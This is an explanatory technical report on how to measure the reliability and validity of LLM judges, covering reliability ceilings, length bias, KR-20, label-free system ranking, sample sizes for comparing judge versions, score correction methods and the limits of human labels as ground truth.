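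*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses the same theory to show that a judge can exceed the human baseline. Suppose two people rate each essay, each with a reliability of 0.5. Their ratings would correlate with each other at 0.5, which is the human baseline, and their average would have a reliability of 0.67. A program with as much random error as one person would correlate with that average at √(0.5 × 0.67), or 0.58. A program that predicted every essay's true score perfectly would reach √0.67, or 0.82, so a judge that beats the human baseline can still have a lot of room to improve.

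Uto checked the formula on simulated essays scored from 0 to 10. When each rater's random error had a standard deviation of 2, the perfect program reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.890 against the average rating. The formula predicted 0.901, and the two simulated raters' agreement with each other was 0.683. The match between kappa and correlation depends on the program's and raters' scores having similar averages and spreads.

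Noisy human ratings can severely limit how well a judge's scores correlate with them. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, using one rating per response. When they averaged ratings by occupation, the estimated reliability was only 0.093, so the expected correlation would be about 0.30 even for a perfect judge. They warn that this estimate doesn't apply to other levels of averaging. Random noise should cancel out in the average, so it doesn't explain why a judge is too strict or too generous. All 33 configurations differed systematically from the workers in their average scores, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring responses 3.2 points lower on a nine-point scale.

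The ceiling is an estimate too. Dividing the observed correlation by it estimates the correlation between the stable parts, but *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the usual confidence interval is wrongly calculated as if the reliabilities were known. In one example, the observed correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, each estimated from a sample of 100. The corrected correlation is 1.2, which is impossible. The usual interval runs from 0.95 to 1, but allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities lowers the bottom end to 0.84. A team with a small reference set could easily conclude that its judge is closer to perfect than the data support.

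### Why there is no floor

Spearman's formula sets no minimum, because the correlation between the stable parts can be anything from −1 to 1. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so random error can't explain the gap. The judge's scores, and therefore its repeatability, were the same in both comparisons, so a team that knew only the repeatability could not have predicted either result.

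Chen and colleagues prove a similar point about whether a judge's verdicts stay stable when texts are edited harmlessly, a more demanding test than rerunning the judge on identical texts. A judge with any level of this stability can have any level of sensitivity to real changes in quality. Methods for making verdicts more consistent, such as combining several runs, therefore have no predictable effect on sensitivity.

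Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest what a stable judge might miss in the digest team's summaries. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more confident, by an average of 12 percentage points. A judge could therefore miss a change from "may improve" to "substantially improves" on every run. Testing for this requires someone to confirm that the edit changed the summary's quality, and they used human annotators to do so.

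### Errors that repeat

Averaging reruns reduces random error but leaves repeated error unchanged. A simple model of length bias shows how much this matters. Suppose that a judge scores summaries as follows:

score = quality + b × length + noise

Quality, length and noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. Only the noise changes between runs, so:

repeatability = (1 + b²) / (2 + b²)

correlation with quality = 1 / √(2 + b²)

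Now suppose that someone on the digest team rewrites the prompt to reward thoroughness, and this accidentally raises b from 0.5 to 2.

| | Old prompt (b = 0.5) | New prompt (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Ceiling, with a perfectly reliable reference | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with quality, one run | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with quality, average of five runs | 0.83 | 0.44 |
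| Correlation with quality, endless runs | 0.89 | 0.45 |

A team choosing prompts by repeatability would adopt the new prompt, although it is much worse. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of pairs in the right order falls from 73% to 63%. Averaging scores over repeated runs helps the old prompt considerably but barely helps the new one, because its main error is the same on every run.

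In the model, length is unrelated to quality. This may underrate the judge, since longer summaries might tend to be better. But the new prompt is still worse unless the correlation between length and quality exceeds about 0.63.

A good judge can also have a repeatability of 0.83. If the team had kept b at 0.5 and cut the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25, repeatability would again be 0.83, but the correlation with quality would be 0.82 instead of 0.41. Higher repeatability is good evidence of improvement when the stable part of the scores hasn't changed, as when the team averages more runs. Rewording the prompt or swapping the model can change the stable part, so higher repeatability after such a change could mean less noise or more bias.

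A team can test for a suspected bias without human labels. It could pad some summaries with harmless words and see whether their scores rise, or swap the order of two answers to check for position bias, which *Reliability without Validity* found even where verdicts were stable. These tests take little effort and are worth running, but each covers only a bias that someone has thought of.

Averaging several judge models also helps less when they share errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that the average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. By its formula, even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only one divided by that correlation in independent judges, which is about 2.0 for the first two datasets and 1.4 for the third. Judges' scores also correlate when they all correctly detect differences in quality, so the formula may understate what a panel adds.

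### Consistency as an entry test

Some researchers check consistency first and compare a judge with people only if it passes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* proposes this order, on the grounds that agreement with people is hard to interpret when the judge's own measurements are unstable. The researchers make small changes to the prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and estimate each text's underlying quality from the judge's scores. They then calculate:

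marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

They treat a value above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that the model is unfit to judge.

The ceiling supports part of this approach, since a very noisy judge can't agree closely with people. A fixed cut-off is harder to defend. In the length-bias model, a repeatability cut-off of 0.7 would reject the old prompt and accept the new one, even though averaging two runs would raise the old prompt's repeatability to 0.71. Marginal reliability also can't distinguish quality from a bias that persists across small changes of wording, because the researchers estimate quality from the judge's scores alone.

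### Zhu's test of reliability statistics

Another problem with such a cut-off is that reliability depends on the texts as well as the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to 15 science questions to measure this effect. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random subset of them. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a sentence on the same subtopic that didn't state the claim. Because Zhu built the answers, the correct verdict on each claim, called the gold verdict, was certain.

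Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each of the ten claims. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers:

KR-20 = (K / (K − 1)) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of claims, p is the share of answers credited with each claim, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. In the gold verdicts, p averages about 0.55 and s is 2.16, so KR-20 is (10/9) × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. This calculation doesn't involve the judge. KR-20 was 0.5231 on the gold verdicts and 0.5223 on the judge's, even though the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong.

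The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to an average of 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within answers, which raised the coefficient again, just as repeated error increases apparent reliability in the length-bias model. The data also can't rule out a modest difference between the two coefficients, since the 95% interval runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

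Zhu next simulated sets of answers, some varying more in quality than others, while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers differed only by chance to 0.68 on the most varied set. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time scored 0.457 on one set, slightly higher than the 0.451 scored by a judge that was wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set.

KR-20 measures consistency across the items on a checklist, not across reruns. Repeatability across reruns also depends on the texts being judged, however. In the length-bias model, halving the standard deviation of summary quality lowers the old prompt's repeatability from 0.56 to 0.33, even though the judge hasn't changed. A team therefore can't compare repeatability figures from different batches of summaries.

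A statistic can attribute variation only to something that varied. Zhu's answers and claims varied, but the judge and prompt stayed the same, so the judge's errors couldn't be separated from differences between answers, differences between claims and the leftover variation. Rerunning the same prompt would add sampling noise at most. In an earlier pilot, two runs on 20 answers gave identical scores, so their reliability coefficient was 1. An inaccurate judge would also get 1 if it repeated its scores exactly.

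Rewording the instructions introduces variation in scores that comes from the judge. Zhu proposes scoring the same answers under three paraphrases and estimating how much the wording affects the scores. In simulations, this worked on average, even for a judge that always gave the same scores under the same prompt. Individual studies were imprecise, though. For that judge, the middle 90% of simulations gave reliability coefficients from 0.67 to 0.99. The method would also count a length bias as stable if it were common to all three wordings.

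Zhu also recommends calculating every coefficient a second time on gold verdicts, to show what an error-free scorer would get on the same texts. The table applies this check to the 180 answers with usable output, using a pass mark of five claims for measures that need one.

| Measure | Judge's verdicts | Gold verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
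| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how well the checklist represents a wider pool of possible claims. Both were higher for the judge than for a scorer that made no errors. Comparing the judge with such a scorer requires gold labels, so it can't replace them, but it can stop a team from attributing a property of the texts to the judge.

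The gold labels also showed that the judge credited 10.4% of missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A developer could start by rewriting those five lines, which no reliability coefficient would have identified.

The study used one small model and constructed answers that repeated checklist claims word for word, so the task was closer to finding sentences than to judging quality. Zhu could not parse the judge's output for another 30 answers, including every answer to two of the questions. Counting these as errors would raise the judge's error rate to 18.3% and lower its pass/fail accuracy from 0.928 to 0.795. The exact figures may not carry over to other judges, but the main argument doesn't depend on them, since it follows from how researchers calculate the coefficients.

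### When judges can rank systems without labels

Under some conditions, a team can recover the true ranking from a judge's scores alone. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies ranking several systems by the average quality of their answers. It assumes unlimited data, so the only uncertainty is about the judges.

The result is encouraging for pass/fail verdicts. Suppose that a judge passes a share g of good summaries and a share h of bad ones. If a share π of a system's summaries is good, then:

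observed pass rate = h + (g − h) × π

If a judge passes good summaries at a higher rate than bad ones, and both rates are the same for every system, a system with a larger share of good summaries always has a higher pass rate. The team doesn't need to know either rate, and the judge can be quite inaccurate. Suppose it passes 70% of good summaries and 40% of bad ones. A system whose summaries are 80% good will have a pass rate of 64%, and one whose summaries are 60% good will have a pass rate of 58%, so the pass rates rank the two systems correctly.

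The argument depends mainly on the assumption that g and h are the same for every system, which Vossler and colleagues call constancy. Suppose that the weaker system writes longer summaries and the judge therefore passes 60% of its bad ones instead of 40%. Its pass rate rises to 66%, above the stronger system's 64%, and the ranking is wrong. The judge must also be better than chance. If it passed 40% of good summaries and 70% of bad ones, pass rates of 64% and 58% would mean that only 20% and 40% of the summaries were good, so the system with the lower pass rate would be the better one.

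Vossler and colleagues also allow for a judge that treats its own answers differently. In that case, two judges and four systems are enough to recover the ranking if each judge treats all the other systems alike and is better than chance.

With three or more score levels, these assumptions no longer guarantee the right ranking. For example, a judge might score summaries from 1 to 3, giving all of system A's summaries a 2 and system B's 40% ones, 30% twos and 30% threes. If the scores are correct, A is better, with an average of 2.0 to B's 1.9. But perhaps the judge gives a 2 to half of the summaries that deserve a 3 and makes no other mistakes. Then 60% of B's summaries deserve a 3 and 40% deserve a 1, so B's true average is 2.2. A's summaries could all still deserve a 2, which would make B better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, with the same error rates for both systems, so collecting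 more scores would not show which system is better.

A team can't confirm constancy without labels, because it concerns how the judge treats summaries whose true quality is known. But the team can sometimes show that constancy is false by comparing two pass/fail judges. If both judges satisfy the assumptions, their pass rates for different systems must lie on a rising straight line, apart from sampling error. A clear departure from the line means that at least one judge treats some systems differently. A good fit doesn't prove that the judges are right, since they may both prefer long summaries. Kim, Garg and colleagues found correlated errors, which make such shared preferences plausible.

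Vossler and colleagues instead propose checking how much the ranking changes as the assumptions become weaker. On five benchmarks, averaging the judges' scores gave rankings that correlated with the reference rankings at 0.77 to 0.94, fairly good for a method that needs no labels. On three of the benchmarks, relaxing the constancy assumption barely changed their statistical model's ranking. On the other two, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86. In those cases, a team would need stronger prior knowledge or some human labels.

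Ordinary confidence intervals also understated the uncertainty. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, intervals from resampling the data were meant to contain 95% of the true ranks but contained only 56%. The researchers' wider intervals, which account for uncertainty about the judges, contained 89%. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 37% and 74%. The reference scores for Omni-MATH came from an automated judge that had seen the solutions, so they are less reliable than the answer key used for GPQA.

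The digest team could use this method to compare several summarising models, but it can't use the theory to identify the best ten of this week's forty summaries. Constancy for individual summaries would require the judge to treat all equally good summaries alike, and any length bias breaks that condition.

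## How many human labels it takes to compare two versions

A few dozen labelled pairs can show that a judge does better than chance, but showing that one version beats another often takes several hundred.

### Beating chance

Suppose that people have picked the better summary in each of n unrelated pairs, with no ties. A judge that guesses will agree with them on about half, give or take a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). At the usual two-sided 5% level, a judge beats chance if its agreement is at least 1.96 of these standard deviations above 0.5. If its true agreement is p, its observed agreement varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To clear the bar 80% of the time, p must be 0.84 of those standard deviations above it. Solving for n gives:

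n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The team therefore needs 47 pairs to detect true agreement of 70%, 85 pairs for 65% and 194 for 60%. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) gives rougher figures of 60, 100 and 300 pairs. These are cautious, since by the formula above they would raise the chance of detection to between 86% and 94%. Qian's own two rounds of human comparisons had 24 and 16 pairs, which could detect only preferences of about 85% or more.

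Beating chance is also a weak test of a judge, since Chen and colleagues' predictors matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes using surface form alone. Showing that a judge with true agreement of 75% beats that figure would take about 285 pairs. It is more efficient to run a simple rule, such as "choose the longer summary", on the same pairs as the judge and compare the two directly.

### Comparing two versions

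Suppose the team runs versions A and B on the same 200 labelled pairs. A agrees with people on 150 and B on 160.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 10 |
| A wrong | 20 | 30 |

Only the 30 disputed pairs can favour either version. If A and B were equally good, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 30 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10, which is about 10% of the time. A five-point lead on 200 pairs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

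*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a less conservative variant for small samples, the mid-p test, which gives a p-value of 0.07 here. The confidence interval it also recommends for paired data (Bonett–Price) puts B's lead between −0.5 and 10.4 points. B is still more likely to be the better version, and the team can reasonably adopt it if switching has no drawbacks. But the team shouldn't report an improvement or build further changes on the assumption that B is better.

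Testing both versions on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If the team had tested A and B on separate sets of 200 pairs and found the same agreement rates, the p-value would have been 0.23. Each set would have needed about 2.4 times as many pairs to match the precision of the paired comparison.

The number of pairs needed depends on the true gain (g) and on the share of pairs on which only one version is right (D):

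n = ((1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²)) / g)²

| True gain in agreement | Pairs needed if D is 15% | Pairs needed if D is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 10 points | 120 | 230 |

The team can run both versions on 470 unlabelled pairs and ask people to judge only the 70 or so on which the versions disagree. If B is right on two-thirds of those pairs, about 70 labels are enough to distinguish its results from chance. But the team can't tell from these labels alone how often either version agrees with people overall.

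Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested several ways of reducing judges' biases on 400 MT-Bench pairs. One was to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts differed. This raised Llama 3.3-70B's agreement with people from 65% to 68%. On 40 pairs, only one of the two versions agreed with people: the new version on 26 and the original on 14, for a p-value of 0.08. For Claude Sonnet 4, combining this method with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%. The split was 69 to 23, which would almost never happen by chance.

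Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of four to five points. That estimate assumes 40 to 50 disputed pairs, but several of the comparisons had 70 to 95, which raises the smallest detectable gain to six or seven points.

The more versions a team tests, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. If the team ran independent tests on 20 versions that were no better than the old one, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. Soumik therefore applied a stricter threshold across 20 comparisons, and an improvement to Llama's judging with a p-value of 0.045 did not meet it.

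### Pairs that share a question

Soumik's 400 pairs came from MT-Bench's 80 questions, so each question had five pairs on average. A version that misinterprets a question may get several of that question's pairs wrong. McNemar's test treats every pair as independent, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for how much this dependence inflates the sample needed:

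design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items in a group, and the ICC is the correlation between results within a group. With five pairs per question and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 400 pairs give as much information as about 286 independent ones. Even a tiny correlation can matter when groups are large. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, so a correlation of only 0.001 within subjects would nearly double the sample needed.

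The usual remedy is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every pair that belongs to each drawn question, and count the pairs twice if the question comes up twice.
3. Calculate B's agreement minus A's.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

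*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) resamples prompts in this way because four candidate answers share each prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for questions with several paraphrases. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, six pairs shared each of 200 research contexts. Resampling whole contexts widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, so the 1,200 pairs gave about as much precision as 740 to 970 independent pairs. The order of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the dependence didn't affect the benchmark's main conclusion.

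This could easily affect the digest team's comparison, because its 780 pairs come from only forty summaries, each of which appears in 39 pairs. In the earlier example, readers sided with B on 70 disputed pairs and with A on 47. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.04, but a single summary that A badly misplaced could account for up to 39 of the disputes. The team should resample summaries instead of pairs, or whole weekly batches once it has enough of them.

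In Arawjo's simulations, most resampling methods gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when there were fewer than 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong results, none reached the intended 95% coverage even at 100 items. A team with a few dozen questions is safer using one pair of results per question and McNemar's test.

### What 30 to 50 labels can detect

Developers often hear that a few dozen labels are enough. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* advises them to label 30 to 50 items, revise the prompt until the judge matches a target share of the labels, such as 85%, and then run a final test on 20 new items.

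For pairwise choices, 30 human labels can be enough to distinguish a judge whose true agreement with humans is about 75% from chance (50%). With 50 labels, the true agreement can be as low as about 70%. Google's example instead uses pass/fail labels, with ten passes and twenty failures. A judge that failed everything would match 67% of those labels, so 50% would be a misleading baseline.

Small sets also give imprecise estimates. A judge that matches the human labels on 17 of the 20 exam items reaches 85% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%. A judge with true agreement of 70% would match at least 17 about one time in nine, and one with true agreement of 85% would match fewer than 17 about a third of the time.

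Comparing two versions is harder still, because only the items that exactly one version gets right help tell them apart. If those make up 15% of items, a set of 40 has about six of them. One version would have to get all six right for the difference to be significant (p = 0.03), since a five-to-one split gives p = 0.22. A set of 30 would have four or five such items, too few for any split to be significant on the exact test.

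Google also suggests drawing repeated samples of 30 from the labelled items, and treats large swings in the score as a sign that the judge is unreliable. But at 85% agreement, the score will have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between samples, whichever judge the team uses. The swings mainly reflect the small sample size, and more labels would reduce them.

Small sets are still good for finding common faults. If a fault affects one summary in ten, a random set of 30 summaries has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Someone who reads the judge's mistakes can then spot and fix it. A set of 30 to 50 is therefore a sensible start for a new judge, but too small for choosing between two versions that are both fairly good.

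### Correcting scores instead of perfecting the judge

The team can estimate how good a system's summaries are on average without a better judge, by measuring the judge's errors on a labelled sample and correcting the average. This correction doesn't change the order of individual summaries, so it can't improve this week's top ten.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a long-established correction for pass/fail verdicts, which reverses the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad items that it fails:

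corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77.

Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting a confidence interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

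Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a different correction, which also works for numerical scores. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference is:

corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled items

If the judge's average is 7.4 and people score the labelled summaries 0.9 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 6.5. In practice, analysts also give the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well those scores predict the human ones. With enough labels, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

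The table shows how the 95% margin of error depends on the method for the example with a true pass rate of 77%, assuming 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points |

With the first correction, the team would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena for all seven judges they tested, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to matching human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough for the correction to help. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for the correction to improve precision.

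The sensitivity–specificity correction works even if the labelled set has a different pass rate from the items the team wants to score, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference would be biased if the pass rates differed. Google's set of ten passes and twenty failures, for example, could suit the correction but not prediction-powered inference.

Choosing the most informative pairs to label can cause a similar problem. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors which balance out across a whole set of pairs may not do so among the selected ones. The team therefore can't reuse its labels on disputed pairs as a random sample.

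A judge that agrees closely with people may still need correction. In a simulated example, Arawjo compares two prompts for an interview-practice tool. The new prompt makes the feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but also shorter. The judge's intraclass correlation with the human scores is 0.83, which most teams would find reassuring, but the judge also rewards length. As a result, its scores for 60 sessions show no difference between the prompts (−0.08 points). After correction with human scores for 15 of those sessions under each prompt, the estimated gain is 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

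The opposite error, finding a difference that doesn't exist, is also common. In Arawjo's simulations with ordered grades, uncorrected judges produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa. Collecting more verdicts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each system. These should be separate from the labels used for tuning, since a prompt overfitted to the labelled items makes the judge's errors look smaller than they are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the judge's error rates on one system to correct another system's results without justification, particularly when the two systems are nearly tied. Vossler and colleagues rely on the assumption that these error rates are constant across systems, which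 a team can test if it has labels for both.

### The factor-of-two limit

The number of labels that a judge can save depends on the correlation (r) between its scores and the human scores on individual items. If the judge scores far more items than people do, n human labels are worth at most about:

n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
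| 0.9 | 526 |

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. A team that plans to correct its scores could choose between judge versions by this correlation, because correction removes a constant bias.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method that uses only the human and judge scores can beat this limit. It also proves that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge matches the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

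The limit is low because a strong model makes few mistakes, and the judge's errors obscure them. The earlier judge that agreed with people on 90% of summaries but caught only half the failures had a correlation of 0.44 with the human labels. With correction, 100 human labels would be about as informative as 125 used without the judge.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller, except when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it was below two for every model. These models are old, but the proof applies to any model as long as judging is about as hard as the task itself. If checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or a strong model judges a weaker one, the gain can be larger. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as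 the model it evaluates could in principle quadruple the value of the labels.

Divekar estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, a task similar to checking the digest's top ten. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. About 48 human-labelled searches would have given the same precision, so $946 of computing saved people from labelling only about 18 more. Most of that money was unnecessary, since 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision. Divekar also used 100 human labels to rank three versions of a commercial search system, which the uncorrected judge could not separate. A live test with customers confirmed the order. This is encouraging, but a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

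The team can also collect human labels where they will help most. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the judge score every item and people score a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the judge predicts people's scores poorly. Its method calculates how many human ratings a study needs for each kind of item to detect a given difference. But under Dorner and colleagues' assumptions, a judge no more accurate than the frontier model it evaluates can reduce the human labels needed to measure that model's pass rate by at most about half, for example from 400 to 200.

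## How far human rankings can serve as ground truth

The calculations so far have mostly treated the human label as the right answer. But people disagree with each other, overlook mistakes, have biases, and may know less than the model they are grading. Some researchers conclude that human labels are a poor standard for judges, and that consistency is a better test.

### The case against human labels

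Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human raters often disagree, miss small errors in long answers, and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. Shared false beliefs are the most serious problem, because adding more raters who hold the same belief only makes the wrong label look more certain. The paper proposes a label-free test suite called SAGE.

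The study also had twenty graduate students compare answers to 50 questions to measure how consistent people are. Each question had six answers, which made 15 pairs, and the students judged every pair in both orders. On the hard version, one model had written all six answers, so they were similar in quality. Instability is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Order violations are the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

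| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| Order violations per question | 2.239 | 6.523 |

The best model had an instability of 0.250 on the hard version, lower than the students' figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The model judged both orders of each pair, while a different student judged each order. The human figure therefore includes disagreement between people and doesn't show that a single student would give contradictory judgments on a third of the pairs.

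Most order violations overlap with the conflicting pairs. Each conflicting pair forces at least one change, which accounts for about five of the 6.5 violations per hard question. Only about 1.5 come from preferences that no single ranking can fit, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Disagreement of this size is a good reason to use several raters. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, there are no ties, and all students are equally likely to pick the better answer and make independent mistakes. An instability of 0.332 then means each student is right 79% of the time. A majority of three would be right 89% of the time, and a majority of five 93%. Real majorities would be right less often, because some pairs are nearly even and students share some mistakes.

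Experts' labels can be wrong too, and their mistakes can count against a model that is right. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished physics research problems and grades only their final answers, so an agent would lose credit for a correct answer if the reference solution were wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind from an audit by physicists of six other physics benchmarks. On three of them, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and blamed the model for only four. The other failures came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or graders that rejected correct answers. One automated grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

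The physicists checked only apparent failures on those benchmarks, so these figures are not overall error rates. Such an audit can't detect a wrong reference solution that the model happened to match, so its corrections tend to favour the model. A team that rechecks labels only where its judge disagrees with people will likewise bias its reference set towards the judge.

### When checkable answers are the better standard

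The objection to treating human rankings as ground truth is strongest when people are judging a matter of fact. The tension in a rope doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a physicist's answer is only evidence, and a correct derivation can show that it is wrong. The objection is weaker when readers choose the more useful of two accurate summaries, because usefulness depends on the readers. They may vote carelessly, but there is no independent correct answer to check their votes against, and a model that knows more physics than they do doesn't necessarily know what they find useful.

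Checkable answers are therefore the better standard when someone can establish the right answer without asking which output people prefer. For example, someone can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a summary reports the paper's main result correctly. Zhu's constructed science answers had this advantage because Zhu knew which claims each answer contained. Checkable answers remain useful when the model is more accurate than the raters, although Ansari and colleagues' audit shows that somebody still has to check the answer key.

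The digest team needs both standards. Readers who haven't seen the paper may well prefer a fluent summary that overstates its findings, though they would object if they knew. The team could ask people who have read the papers to mark unsupported claims, then ask ordinary readers to rank the summaries that pass. It should score each judge version on the two tasks separately. With only an overall preference score, a new version that gains more on style than it loses on accuracy could look like an improvement.

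Accuracy checks can't replace the readers' ranking, since a summary can report every number correctly and still be useless.

### The held-out-human baseline

For questions of preference, the practical problem is how to assess an automated evaluator when the human raters disagree. A study by He and colleagues examined this on three software-engineering benchmarks. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code.

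Studies like these usually pool each item's ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat it as the truth. A median is an easier target than one person's rating, so He and colleagues compare the judge with a held-out-human baseline. They remove each rater in turn, compare that person's ratings with the median of the others, and calculate one alpha from all the comparisons.

| Quality rated | Judge and pooled label | Person and person | Held-out person and the rest |
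|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message explains why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit message describes what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Java summary covers the content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The judges are the best ones from the original studies. On two of these four qualities, the judge seems to beat people, but not when measured against the fairer baseline. It scored below that baseline in all nine comparisons by He and colleagues, although the gap on "why" was small and the gap on readability could be due to chance.

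Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. They used prompts that the original researchers had chosen for older models, so new prompts might have helped. CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, beat the human baseline on readability, reaching 0.52 against the held-out person's 0.40. Its lead was statistically significant only when CodeVisionary and the held-out person were both compared with the same eight-person median.

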